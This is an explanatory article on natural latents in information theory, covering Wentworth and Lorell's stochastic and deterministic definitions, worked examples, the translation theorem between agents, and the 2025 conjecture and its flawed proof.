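# Stochastic natural latents: what they are, how they differ from deterministic ones, and whether the deterministic kind suffices

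## The original definition of a natural latent, 2023 to mid-2024

A natural latent is a variable in a probabilistic model that captures all and only the information that several parts of the world share. The temperature of a gas is a standard example. Any sizeable chunk of the gas reveals the temperature, and once an observer knows it, the detailed state of one chunk doesn't help predict that of another. The AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell introduced the concept in 2023. Under their first definition, later called stochastic, the variable can still be partly random to an observer who has seen every part. A deterministic definition, which followed in 2024, requires each part alone to determine the variable's value. Until 2026, it was an open mathematical question whether a deterministic natural latent of comparable quality exists whenever a stochastic one does.

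### The question behind the definition

Natural latents belong to the natural abstraction agenda, Wentworth's research programme on whether different minds in the same environment arrive at the same concepts, and how to prove it. The difficulty, which *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) traces to the philosopher W. V. Quine, is that two models can make identical predictions while their internal variables have nothing in common. Yet people do agree on concepts. There are 2^(2^8,000,000) ways to sort one-megabyte images into dogs and non-dogs, so learning one of them from labelled examples alone would take about 2^8,000,000 examples, according to Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents: The Concepts* (2024). A person needs only one to five. People must therefore identify nearly all the candidate concepts before they hear the words, and different people must identify roughly the same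 ones. The practical interest for AI is in matching variables inside a neural network to human concepts. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024) presents this as the hard part both of interpreting such networks and of teaching them human values.

The agenda's earlier theorems fell short of this goal. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) pointed out in *Natural Abstractions* that most of them described infinite limits, such as the information that survives over unlimited distance. These limits leave out information like the speed of a rotating gear, which matters a few feet away but is lost in noise long before it reaches another galaxy. They also noted that no theorem yet implied that different minds converge. Natural latents avoid the problem with limits, because the definition applies to as few as two variables and comes with explicit error bounds. Another objection still applies, which is that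 how much information two variables share depends on which variables one uses to describe the world. For example, the positions of two particles may be strongly related while their centre of mass and separation, an equivalent description, are not. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents agree on the choice of variables.

### Measuring shared information

The definition rests on a few quantities from information theory, all in bits. The entropy H(Y) measures uncertainty about a variable Y: one bit for a fair coin, two bits for a uniform choice among four values. The conditional entropy H(Y|Z) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after an observer learns Z. Mutual information is the reduction,

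I(Y;Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z),

and it is zero exactly when Y and Z are independent. Conditional mutual information, I(Y;Z|W) = H(Y|W) − H(Y|Z,W), is the same reduction for an observer who already knows W.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes. D(P‖Q) is the average of log2(P/Q) when outcomes come from P, which is the average evidence, in bits, that an outcome provides for P over Q if P is true. Conditional mutual information is a special case, because I(X1;X2|Λ) equals the divergence between the true joint distribution of X1, X2 and Λ and the distribution obtained by making X1 and X2 independent given Λ. Wentworth and Lorell usually write their errors as KL divergences. *A Visual Guide to Natural Latents*, an introduction by another writer, uses mutual informations, which give the same numbers.

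### The two conditions

*Natural Latents: The Math* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) defines a latent Λ over a pair of observables X = (X1, X2) by a conditional distribution P(Λ|X), which is a rule for drawing a value of Λ given X. The observables are parts of the world whose joint distribution the agents agree on. The world fixes that distribution, P(X), and different agents add different latents to it. The rule can be deterministic, as when Λ is the average energy of a gas in state X. It can also be random, as when Λ is a die's unknown bias and P(Λ|X) is the posterior distribution of that bias given the rolls X.

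A latent is natural if it satisfies two conditions.

- **Mediation:** I(X1;X2|Λ) = 0. The observables are independent given the latent, so the latent carries all the information they share.
- **Stochastic redundancy:** I(Λ;X1|X2) = 0 and I(Λ;X2|X1) = 0. Once an observer knows one observable, the other adds nothing about the latent, so the latent carries only shared information.

In realistic cases the three quantities are small rather than zero, and each counts as an approximation error ε. For two well-separated chunks of gas near equilibrium, Wentworth and Lorell give the pair (pressure, temperature) as a natural latent. The low-level states of the chunks are very nearly independent given that pair, and an observer can estimate the pair precisely from either chunk.

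A case small enough to check by hand shows what the conditions rule out. Let X1 and X2 each take values from 1 to 4. With equal chance, both fall in the block {1,2} or both fall in the block {3,4}, and within the block they are independent and uniform. Each observable has two bits of entropy, and the two share exactly one bit, namely which block they are in. Call that block label B. Here are the errors for B and for some rival latents, in bits:

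| Latent Λ | I(X1;X2\|Λ) | I(Λ;X1\|X2) | I(Λ;X2\|X1) | H(Λ\|X1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block label B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B and an unrelated fair coin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A constant | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X1 itself | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The whole pair (X1, X2) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The constant doesn't explain the shared bit. X1 contains too much, because it also records which of the two values within the block came up, and X2 gives no information about that.

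In the second row, the latent is B with a fair coin appended that is independent of X1 and X2. The coin does not affect the independence within a block, so mediation still holds. An observer who knows X1 is uncertain about one bit of the latent, the coin, and learning X2 does not reduce that uncertainty, so I(Λ;X2|X1) = 1 − 1 = 0. All three stochastic errors are therefore zero, even though the coin remains unknown given both observables. The same latent fails the later deterministic condition by a full bit, because that condition's errors are H(Λ|X1) and H(Λ|X2). A stochastic natural latent need not contain such randomness, since B alone, which has none, also qualifies.

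### Why the definition allowed randomness

The 2023 definition allowed latents to be random because of cases like a die of unknown bias that someone rolls many times. If all randomness in latents were as useless as an appended coin, there would be little reason to allow it. With more than two observables, the 2023 redundancy condition means that an observer can ignore any single one without losing information about the latent: I(Λ;Xi|all the others) = 0 for every i. The bias satisfies both conditions of the definition to a good approximation, because the rolls are independent given the bias and one roll more or less hardly changes the estimate of it.

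However, the bias is not a function of the rolls. The obvious deterministic substitute is the list of frequencies with which the faces came up, but Wentworth and Lorell showed that it fails both conditions. Suppose a coin came up heads in exactly 612 of 1,000 flips, and the first 999 flips contain 611 heads. The last flip must then be heads, so the flips are not independent given the exact count, and mediation fails. Redundancy also fails, because an observer who has seen 999 flips still learns something about the count from the last one. For a roughly fair coin, it fails by nearly one bit.

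A bias drawn from its posterior avoids the problem because the randomness of the draw hides the fine digits. Wentworth and Lorell put the uncertainty about the bias after 1,000 flips at roughly 0.03 in either direction. A single flip moves the estimate by only about 0.001, too little to notice against that uncertainty. They called this small uncertainty "load-bearing" and warned that the subtlest mistakes in using natural latents tend to involve it. In the 2025 post introducing their later paper, they recalled that they had known the deterministic version was cleaner but had stayed with the stochastic one because they feared losing the generality that real cases need.

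How well the die example works depends on how the rolls are grouped into observables. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* splits 1,000 flips into two batches of 500, treats each batch as one observable, and counts the bias as natural because either batch gives a reasonable estimate of it. This grouping leaves an error that more data does not remove. For an observer who has seen one long run, a second run of equal length doubles the sample and halves the variance of the posterior, which amounts to half a bit of information about the bias. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) confirms the figure for two-outcome rolls, showing that I(Λ;X2|X1) approaches half a bit as the runs get longer. That error may be tolerable when the runs determine the bias to many digits, but it is not close to zero, and it does not show up in the single-roll version of redundancy.

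### Resampling, minimality and maximality

The 2023 results all come from one theorem. If Λ mediates between X1 and X2, another latent Λ′ satisfies redundancy, and the two latents are independent given X, then Λ contains everything that Λ′ reveals about X. Wentworth and Lorell picture Λ as a pipe between the two observables, so whatever an observer can learn from either end must have gone through it.

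The block example shows why the proviso is needed. Let Λ be B together with the fair coin, and let Λ′ record whether the coin and the parity of X1 match. On its own, Λ′ is independent of X, so it trivially satisfies redundancy. But someone who knows Λ, and therefore the coin, can work out the parity of X1 from Λ′, which they could not do from Λ alone. This is possible because both latents depend on the coin, which is not part of X.

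Resampling removes the side channel. An agent can always discard the value of any latent Λ and draw a new one from P(Λ|X), using randomness independent of everything else. The new latent has the same joint distribution with X as the old one, so all three errors are unchanged, and it is connected to other variables only through X. The proviso can therefore be assumed without loss of generality.

Two properties of a resampled natural latent follow.

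- **Minimality.** Any other latent that mediates between the observables contains at least as much information about X as the natural latent does. In this sense the natural latent is the smallest complete explanation of the dependence.
- **Maximality.** The natural latent contains at least as much information about X as any other latent that satisfies redundancy. It is the largest thing that both observables reveal equally.

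Conversely, a mediator that is minimal with respect to every other mediator is natural. X1 and X2 each trivially mediate between X1 and X2, so such a mediator must satisfy redundancy.

Each step of the proof adds up KL errors, so the approximate versions give numerical error bounds. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, two people each flip the same coin 1,000 times, with every bias equally likely beforehand, and each notes the median, which is in effect whether heads or tails came up more often. The medians nearly always agree. Given one person's flips, the average remaining uncertainty about the other's median is 0.058 bits, almost all of it from coins that are close to fair. The theorem then guarantees that the bias contains everything the median reveals about the flips, to within 0.12 bits, and tracking the errors more carefully halves that bound.

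For two agents with the same predictions, minimality and maximality together mean that any two natural latents carry the same information about X, though they need not be the same variable. For a long run of coin flips, the bias is a natural latent, and so, in Wentworth and Lorell's example, is the bias plus the rainfall in Honolulu on a date in 2033. In 2023 they addressed this with a "standard form", which replaces each value of the latent with the probabilities it assigns to the possible states of X. This removes the rainfall but not the posterior spread in the bias itself, because different biases assign different probabilities. In June 2024 they added a proof that two natural latents almost determine each other if X almost determines both, a first step toward the deterministic definition.

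### When no good natural latent exists

Many pairs of variables have no useful natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell's example is two flips of a coin of unknown bias. The bias mediates between the flips, but one flip gives little information about it. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the two flips share only 0.08 bits of information. Taking the bias as the latent explains all of this shared information but leaves a redundancy error of 0.20 bits for each flip, which is larger than the amount explained. A constant latent has no redundancy error, but it explains none of the shared information.

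An identity in *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* shows where the squeeze comes from. For any latent over any two observables,

I(Λ;X1|X2) + I(Λ;X2|X1) = I(Λ;X) − I(X1;X2) + I(X1;X2|Λ).

The redundancy errors add up to the information the latent carries about X beyond I(X1;X2), plus any dependence between X1 and X2 that it leaves unexplained. All errors are zero only if the latent explains all of the dependence while carrying exactly I(X1;X2) bits about X, and usually no latent does both. Wentworth and Lorell described the exceptions in a March 2025 draft of their paper, which still used the stochastic definition. An exact natural latent exists only when some function of X1 always equals some function of X2, and X1 and X2 are independent given that shared value. The example above has this block structure.

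A little noise can destroy such structure. If X1 is a fair bit and X2 copies it, the bit is an exact natural latent. *Two Classical Answers to "What Do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) finds that if a fresh random bit replaces the copy one percent of the time, the shared information drops only from 1 to 0.955 bits, but no non-constant function of X1 still agrees with a function of X2 with certainty. Approximate latents survive such noise, but sometimes with an appreciable error. For two normally distributed variables whose correlation is close to 1, the best compromise between mediation and redundancy still leaves errors of about a fifth of a bit.

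### Tiny mixtures

The results so far assume that the two agents make identical predictions. Wentworth's *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (June 2024) gives a counterexample showing that nearly identical predictions are not enough. In it, a channel carries a million random bits, with input X1 and output X2. One agent is almost sure that the channel works and X2 equals X1, but gives probability 2^−50 to the output being unrelated noise. The other agent is equally sure that the output is unrelated noise, and gives probability 2^−50 to the channel working.

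The KL divergence between the two agents' distributions is only about 50 bits in either direction. For the first agent, X1 is a natural latent with an error of about 2^−30 bits. For the second, the empty latent is natural with an error of the same size. Yet X1 carries a million bits about the world, and the empty latent carries none. Enlarging the channel can make this mismatch arbitrarily large relative to the divergence, so no bound proportional to the divergence can hold.

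Some readers doubted that this was a defect. They argued that a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can rightly overturn a scientist's picture of a large system, and that the two agents' worlds here really are very different. The argument has force, because 50 bits is small compared with a million but still means odds of about 10^15 to one. Wentworth suggested that KL divergence might be the wrong measure of closeness, and also considered adding a robustness requirement to the definition. A partial repair came in July 2024. It draws a fresh copy of each observable from its distribution given all the others, and uses the set of copies as the latent. If two agents both do this, their latents' implications for X differ by a bounded amount, about 100 bits in the channel example, though the general bound grows with the number of observables and Wentworth called it mediocre. An October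 2024 post, *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents*, still listed tiny mixtures as the main remaining loophole, and noted that agents whose predictions differ could in principle settle the disagreement by experiment.

*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural*, a follow-up from August 2024, gives conditions under which a latent that is natural over a mixture of distributions is also natural over each component. Its motivating question was what makes the redness of a marker and the redness of a car instances of the same thing. Suppose an agent's distribution is a weighted mixture of several others, with weights αj, and a latent is natural over the mixture with error ε. If small changes in the weights leave the error unchanged to first order, then the same latent is natural over each component j, with error at most ε/αj. The redundancy bound holds even without this robustness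 assumption, which only mediation needs.

Because the theorem divides the error over the mixture by αj, its bound is weak for components with very small weight. In the channel example, the unlikely component has weight 2^−50, so an error of 2^−30 bits over the mixture allows an error of about a million bits over that component, which is the error X1 has there. The theorem is useful for concepts that span several common situations, such as redness across markers and cars, but it guarantees almost nothing in a situation that an agent considers nearly impossible.

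## The deterministic definition and translation between agents, 2024 to 2025

In July 2024, Wentworth and Lorell's *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* introduced a stricter version of the concept. It kept the mediation condition but required each observable to determine the latent almost completely. This made the proofs much shorter and gave a simpler result about agents with different concepts, that one agent's latent is nearly a function of the other's.

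### Deterministic redundancy

A deterministic natural latent Λ over X1 and X2 makes three quantities small: the mediation error I(X1;X2|Λ), as before, and the conditional entropies H(Λ|X1) and H(Λ|X2). If all three are zero, Λ is a function of X1 and also of X2.

Wentworth and Lorell call any latent that satisfies redundancy a "redund", whether or not it also mediates. Their example is the colour of a bike in a photograph, where the observables are small patches of the picture and each patch alone reveals the colour.

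The old and new redundancy errors differ by one term:

H(Λ|X1) = I(Λ;X2|X1) + H(Λ|X1,X2).

The first term on the right is the stochastic redundancy error. The second is the randomness left in the latent once both observables are known, so appended noise, such as the coin in the block example, now counts as error. Neither term can be negative, so every deterministic natural latent is also a stochastic one, with errors no larger.

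Wentworth and Lorell measure "approximately determined" by conditional entropy alone, and they leave open whether this implies other senses of the phrase. It does imply the most obvious one, that Λ can be guessed reliably from X1. Someone who sees X1 and guesses the most likely value of Λ is wrong with probability at most H(Λ|X1)/2, with entropy measured in bits. But a guess can be reliable even when the entropy is high. Suppose that, given X1, Λ is zero except for a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a million random bits. Guessing zero is then nearly always right, but the entropy is about 1,000 bits.

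### A mediator determines any redund

The central theorem concerns two latents. If Λ mediates between X1 and X2, and Λ′ is a redund, then Λ determines Λ′. With errors included,

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + H(Λ′|X1) + H(Λ′|X2).

The proof takes a few lines. First split the uncertainty about Λ′ into a part that X1 would remove and a part that it would not:

H(Λ′|Λ) = I(Λ′;X1|Λ) + H(Λ′|Λ,X1).

The second part is at most H(Λ′|X1), because knowing Λ as well cannot raise the average uncertainty. For the first part, note that Λ′ and X2 together give at least as much information about X1 as Λ′ alone:

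I(Λ′;X1|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ′;X1|Λ,X2).

The last term cannot exceed the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains given X2, which is at most H(Λ′|X2). Adding the pieces gives the theorem.

Wentworth and Lorell prove the same bound with diagrams. They start from the mediation diagram, in which arrows run from Λ to X1 and X2, and attach a copy of Λ′ to each of X1 and X2. By their Dangly Bit Lemma, each copy adds at most its conditional entropy given the variable it is attached to. Deleting X1 and X2 leaves a diagram with arrows from Λ to the two copies of Λ′, whose error is exactly H(Λ′|Λ).

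Neither proof assumes anything about how the two latents relate to each other, whereas the 2023 theorem required them to be independent given X. That requirement was needed because of a counterexample, a latent that records whether a coin flip matched the parity of X1. Deterministic redundancy rules out this latent, because knowing X1 doesn't reveal how the coin landed and so leaves one bit of uncertainty about the latent.

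Three corollaries follow by choosing which latent plays which part.

- **Minimality.** If Λ is natural, any other mediator determines it.
- **Maximality.** If Λ is natural, it determines any other redund.
- **Uniqueness.** If two latents are both natural, each determines the other. When all their errors are at most ε, each has at most 3ε bits of entropy given the other.

The main advantage of the deterministic definition over the stochastic one from 2023 is uniqueness, since two stochastic natural latents had to agree only in what they revealed about X. Its main drawback is that it gives up a general way to construct a candidate latent. Under the stochastic definition, resampling each observable given the others always produced a candidate with errors comparable to the best available. A resampled variable contains fresh randomness, so the observables do not generally determine its value,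 and the deterministic proofs do not provide another construction.

### Two batches of coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the theorem with the coin example from 2023, except that one person, Carol, now does both batches of 1,000 flips. The observables X1 and X2 are the two batches, the mediator Λ is the bias, and the redund Λ′ is the median of the first batch.

The bias mediates exactly, and the first batch fixes its own median exactly. The only error is H(Λ′|X2), the uncertainty about the first batch's median for someone who has seen only the second. Let N1 and N2 be the numbers of heads. Every value of N2 from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely, and for n = 1,000,

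P(N1|N2) = C(n,N1) · B(N1+N2+1, 2n−N1−N2+1) / B(N2+1, n−N2+1),

where C is the binomial coefficient and B is the beta function. Summing over values of N1 below 500 gives the probability of a tails median, and so the entropy for each N2. If the second batch has 500 heads, the first median is close to a toss-up and the entropy is about one bit. At 520 heads it is about 0.7 bits, and at 600 it is almost zero. Averaging over all 1,001 values gives the figure of 0.058 bits.

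The general bound in the paper is ε_med + 2ε_red, where ε_red is the larger of the two redundancy errors. This gives 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Because one of the two redundancy errors is zero, adding them separately instead of doubling the larger one gives a tighter bound of 0.058 bits. The true value of H(Λ′|Λ) is lower still, about 0.041 bits, because the bias predicts the first batch better than a second batch does.

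The median is a good redund but a poor natural latent, because it explains little of what the batches share. The bias has the opposite problem. As a real number it has infinitely many digits, and no batch can fix them all, which is why the July 2024 post speaks of the bias "to reasonable precision". The choice of precision involves a trade-off. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and three latents computed from the first batch have the following errors, in bits:

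| Latent | I(X1;X2\|Λ) | H(Λ\|X1) | H(Λ\|X2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2.9 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Frequency of heads, in steps of 1/16 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Exact number of heads | 0 | 0 | 6.1 |

Of the three step sizes, a sixteenth gives the best compromise, with a total error of about 1.3 bits. Longer batches justify finer steps, but if the steps shrink in proportion to the uncertainty of the estimate, the errors stay about the same while the shared information grows. The bias of a coin is therefore only loosely a natural latent, because the errors are small compared with several bits of shared information but never close to zero.

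How the flips are grouped also matters more than it did under the 2023 definition. The September 2025 paper still gives 1,000 single die rolls as an example because any 999 of them give nearly the same estimate of the bias, but that meets only the old redundancy condition. The paper's own definition requires each roll alone to determine the bias, which no single roll can do. The paper's alternative grouping, two batches of 500 rolls, does satisfy the definition.

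A better fit is a system that moves around thoroughly within each of several regions but almost never crosses between them. The two observables are its state now and its state after a long time. Each reveals the region, and given the region they are nearly independent. Wentworth and Lorell describe this as timescale separation in a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present one.

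### The translation theorem

The paper applies these results to two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to X1 and X2 but explain the dependence between the variables with different latents, ΛA and ΛB. Each latent mediates between X1 and X2. Alice doesn't know Bob's latent, so she wants a guarantee that hers is a function of his whichever mediating latent he uses. The theorem is that she has this guarantee if and only if her latent is natural.

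The "if" half follows from minimality, since Bob's latent is a mediator and any mediator determines a natural latent. The "only if" half holds because Bob can always choose X1 or X2 as his latent. X1 is a valid choice because X1 and X2 are independent given X1, and X2 is valid for the same reason. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X1 alone and also of X2 alone, which is the redundancy condition. Her latent satisfies mediation by assumption, so it is a natural latent.

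In the block example, Bob can recover Alice's latent if she uses the block label, because X1 and X2 each reveal it. If she uses X1 and Bob uses X2, he can recover the block but not which of its two values X1 took, so the translation loses one bit.

Both directions of the result also hold approximately. If Alice's redundancy errors are r1 and r2, her latent has at most r1 + r2 bits of entropy given any exact mediator. If Bob's latent is only an approximate mediator, the bound increases by his mediation error. Conversely, if Alice's latent has at most δ bits of entropy given every exact mediator, then r1 and r2 are each at most δ.

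The "only if" half requires the assumption that Alice's latent mediates. Without it, she could use a constant, which anyone can recover but which explains nothing. The guarantee also applies in only one direction, because Bob's latent may contain much that Alice's lacks. Translation works both ways only if his latent is natural too.

Wentworth and Lorell see uses for this in science as well as communication. If an old theory correctly predicts two parts of the world, and a new theory introduces latents that explain all the interaction between those parts, then a natural latent of the old theory can still be expressed in the new one. They suggest scientists could use this to check whether a concept is likely to survive a future change of theory.

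Bob's latent is guaranteed to contain the information in Alice's, but that information may be hard to extract. If Bob stores an encrypted copy of X1 under a fixed key, his latent still determines Alice's, though she might never manage to recover hers from it. Wentworth and Lorell describe translatability as holding "in principle", and they leave the agents to discover which words refer to which latents. Much of the work of interpreting a neural network would remain, because the difficulty there is finding a concept among the network's internal variables.

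### What Alice and Bob must already share

The agents first need to agree on some observables, and one pair of variables is enough. But the theory doesn't explain how to pick such a pair out of a raw stream of data, and a person and a machine with different sensors may not have an obvious one. The deterministic condition also requires each observable to nearly determine the concept. One reader of the September paper objected that people often care about things that ordinary sensor readings don't come close to determining.

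Redundancy helps somewhat when the agents see different things. If Alice sees only X1 and Bob sees only X2, they can both compute a latent that each observable determines on its own. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* considers this situation with two cameras in opposite corners of a room. The error floors for noisy, normally distributed observables then limit how closely the two observers' versions of a concept can match.

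The theorem also requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions. Its bounds allow for errors in mediation and redundancy, but not for disagreement about P(X1,X2). The million-bit channel from *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* is still a counterexample, because its two latents, X1 and a constant, involve no randomness beyond the observables. Each satisfies the deterministic conditions almost perfectly under its own agent's distribution, yet they differ by a million bits.

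This limits what the theorem can establish about an AI system that predicts better than people do. A version that tolerated small disagreements would guarantee a translation when the system's predictions were only slightly better. As one remedy, Wentworth considered defining naturalness under a single true distribution that both agents try to approximate. He has also pointed to *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*, a July 2024 post about idealised reasoners that consider every computable hypothesis and favour those with shorter programs. Its version of natural latents measures information by program length, so it doesn't need a shared probability distribution in the same way. A reader replied that the two reasoners still observe the same data. If so, the approach still assumes shared observables, even though it relaxes the assumption of shared predictions.

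Finally, the agents must divide the observables into the same parts. The coin flips, for example, have a usable latent when divided into two long batches, but not when divided into a thousand single flips. Under condensation, a theory of concepts by Sam Eisenstat, the agents still need the same list of parts, but they don't have to choose in advance which parts share a concept. The theory allows a separate latent for every subset of the observables, so a model can represent something that two parts share and a third lacks. *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* (2026) shows that the agreement between two exact natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's agreement theorem. The guarantee is weaker in the general case, because one agent can recover the other's latent for a subset only by combining its own latents for that subset and for all larger subsets containing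 it.

### Why the paper changed definitions

The March 2025 version of the paper proved a more awkward translation theorem for stochastic latents. Alice's model specifies how ΛA relates to X, and Bob's specifies how ΛB relates to X, but nothing specifies how the two latents relate to each other. Wentworth and Lorell therefore assumed that the latents were independent given X, which the draft calls "that pesky independent latents condition". *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* had argued for this assumption on the grounds that two agents who study the same spreadsheet separately are connected only through the data. If the condition fails, Alice can force it by resampling her latent, but the guarantee then applies to the new copy, not to her original latent.

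Even with that condition, Alice's latent is only a stochastic function of Bob's under the March theorem. Given ΛB, her latent contains no further information about X, so Bob can use his own randomness to generate a variable that relates to X exactly as hers does, but he cannot recover her value. Suppose both agents represent a coin's bias by a random draw from its posterior distribution. Bob can produce a draw that predicts flips as well as Alice's, but its digits will differ from hers.

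The September version avoids both complications. In the exact case, ΛA is a function of X1, which already appears in Bob's model, so that model determines how ΛA relates to ΛB. In the approximate case, the bound holds regardless of how the two latents are related. Wentworth and Lorell had noted in March that the independence condition holds automatically when Alice's latent is a function of the observables. The September version treats this as the general case, and Bob can then recover the value of Alice's latent.

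In the post that introduced the September version, Wentworth and Lorell called the earlier paper "mediocre" and mainly blamed its use of stochastic latents. They had feared losing coverage of distributions that have a good stochastic natural latent, such as a bias sampled from its posterior, but no comparably good deterministic one. The March theorem would cover such a distribution, but the September theorem would give only a weak bound or none of interest. They switched to the deterministic definition once they believed they had proved that no such distribution exists. That proof turned out to have a fatal flaw. The flaw did not affect the translation theorem, but it was again uncertain whether the deterministic version covered everything the stochastic one did.

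## The conjecture and the proof that failed, April 2025 to early 2026

On 21 April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof of their conjecture that any two observables with a stochastic natural latent also have a deterministic one. Specifically, if the stochastic latent's three errors are each at most ε, there should be a deterministic latent whose three errors are each at most a small multiple of ε, such as 2ε or 3ε. The deterministic latent could be a different variable from the stochastic one.

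The same multiple had to work for every ε. Without a limit on the multiple, the problem would be trivial. A constant latent's only error is I(X1;X2), so every pair of observables has a deterministic natural latent if a large enough error is allowed. Wentworth and Lorell also said they might pay part of the bounty for a counterexample, depending on how thoroughly it ruled out similar results.

### The exact case

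When ε is zero, the conjecture is true and the proof is short. Suppose Λ satisfies the stochastic conditions exactly. For an observer who knows X2, X1 adds nothing about Λ, so P(Λ|X1,X2) = P(Λ|X2). The other redundancy condition gives P(Λ|X1,X2) = P(Λ|X1). With probability 1, therefore,

P(Λ|X1) = P(Λ|X2).

We can treat this shared distribution as a variable, Δ, whose values are probability distributions over Λ. X1 and X2 each determine Δ on their own, so H(Δ|X1) and H(Δ|X2) are both zero.

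It remains to check mediation. Δ already gives the probabilities of Λ that an observer of both X1 and X2 would assign, so X1 adds nothing about Λ once Δ is known, and I(X1;Λ|Δ) = 0. Then

I(X1;X2|Δ) ≤ I(X1;Λ|Δ) + I(X1;X2|Λ,Δ) ≤ 0 + I(X1;X2|Λ) = 0.

The first inequality holds because X2 and Λ together give at least as much information about X1 as X2 alone. The second holds because Δ is a function of X1. So Δ is an exact deterministic natural latent. In the block example with a fair coin appended to the block label, every X in the first block gives the same Δ, "first block, coin even", so Δ records the block but not the result of the coin flip.

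With small errors, P(Λ|X1) and P(Λ|X2) are usually close but not equal. Each value of X1 may then give a slightly different distribution over Λ, which makes Δ as detailed as X1, and X2 may be far from determining it. Rounding the distributions to a coarse grid may not fix this, because two nearly equal distributions can still fall on opposite sides of a grid line. Coarser grids make this rarer but discard more of the information the observables share.

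### Thirty-two coins

A reader of the bounty announcement proposed an example of this trade-off. There are 32 coins, labelled with the five-bit strings from 00000 to 11111. The probability of heads rises in equal steps from 0 for the first coin to 1 for the last. Someone picks a coin at random and flips it 200 times, then 200 times more. X1 and X2 are the numbers of heads in the two batches, and the latent is the coin's label.

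The label mediates exactly, and its stochastic redundancy errors are about 0.45 bits each. But it is a poor deterministic latent, since 200 flips leave about 1.7 bits of uncertainty about which coin it was. Most of that uncertainty is in the last digits of the label, so the natural move is to drop some of them. These are the approximate errors, in bits, when the latent is only the first few digits:

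| Digits kept | I(X1;X2\|Λ) | H(Λ\|X1) and H(Λ\|X2), each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.7 |

The reader suggested that the first digit alone, which records whether the coin favours heads or tails, would be nearly as good a natural latent as the full label. Wentworth replied that the first digit satisfies redundancy but not mediation. Two batches from a coin that favours heads are still strongly related, because the coin might land heads 55 percent of the time or 95 percent. The first digit leaves about 2.0 of the 2.9 bits the batches share unexplained.

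With three digits, the largest error is much smaller, about 0.6 bits. This is not far above the label's 0.45, so the conjecture holds comfortably for these coins. Wentworth considered this approach promising, but a general proof would have to show that a good cutoff always exists and also cover latents with no low-order digits to drop, such as a single bit only weakly related to the observables.

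### The proof of August 2025

On 22 August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists". The proof gave a deterministic latent with errors of at most 9ε.

The proof first resamples the latent, replacing Λ with a fresh draw Λ′ from P(Λ|X2). Since Λ′ depends on the observables only through X2, the error I(Λ′;X1|X2) is exactly zero. Wentworth and Lorell relied on a theorem from their companion post *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025) to bound the other redundancy error by 9ε.

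The same theorem also applied to mediation, because the stochastic definition is symmetric in X1, X2 and Λ. Its three conditions together require any two of these variables to be nearly independent given the third, so the variables can swap roles. Redrawing Λ from X2 produces the same joint distribution as keeping Λ and redrawing X1 from X2. Applying the theorem to the redrawn X1 therefore bounds the mediation error by 9ε.

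Next, the proof considers all latents that do at least as well as Λ′ on all three errors, and picks one that is Pareto optimal, meaning that no error can fall without another rising. Such a latent minimises some weighted sum of the errors, so small changes to P(Λ|X) cannot reduce that sum to first order. Wentworth and Lorell wrote this condition for two values λ and λ′ that can both occur with the same X2, and subtracted one equation from the other. With weights w for redundancy and v for mediation, the result is

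w log[P(λ|X2)/P(λ′|X2)] = w log[P(λ|X1)/P(λ′|X1)] + v log[P(X1|λ)/P(X1|λ′)].

The left side depends only on X2 and the right side only on X1. Wentworth and Lorell assumed that every combination of values has positive probability, so X1 can vary while X2 stays fixed, and both sides must be constant. The odds of λ against λ′ therefore don't depend on X2, so seeing λ rather than λ′ gives no evidence about X2. It gives none about X1 either, because the latent depends on X1 only through X2. The difference between the two values is noise, like the appended coin, and merging them doesn't increase any of the errors.

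Once all such values have been merged, each value of X2 is compatible with only one value of the latent. The latent is therefore a function of X2, so H(Λ|X2) is zero and H(Λ|X1) equals the stochastic error I(Λ;X2|X1), which is at most 9ε.

In an example from the discussion of the proof, a room's temperature affects both whether a mirror fogs and whether a person has goosebumps. Someone who sees both still does not know the exact temperature. Resampling draws a new temperature based on the state of the mirror, and merging then groups the temperatures that imply the same thing about the mirror. The result is roughly a two-valued variable, "cold enough to fog" or not. This works only if nearly the same temperatures cause goosebumps, since otherwise the temperature wouldn't be a good natural latent.

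### The flaw in the resampling theorem

Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood had planned to try for the bounty, but the proof appeared just before they started. As they recount in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (January 2026), they instead decided to work through the proof and try to improve the factor of nine. After about 20 hours they found a fatal error in the resampling theorem, and they reported the error in October 2025.

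The theorem's proof first shrinks the errors by replacing Λ with a latent that shows Λ's value with a small probability z and is otherwise blank. This multiplies every error by z, so a bound that holds for arbitrarily small errors must hold for all errors. The proof then replaces each KL divergence with a squared distance between the square roots of the probabilities, because the two are nearly proportional when the distributions are nearly equal. The unsquared distance obeys the triangle inequality, which KL divergence does not, so the proof can go from the resampled distribution to the one it should match in three steps and add up their lengths. Each step is no longer than the distance that corresponds to an error of ε, so the total is at most three times that distance, and squaring it gives the factor of nine.

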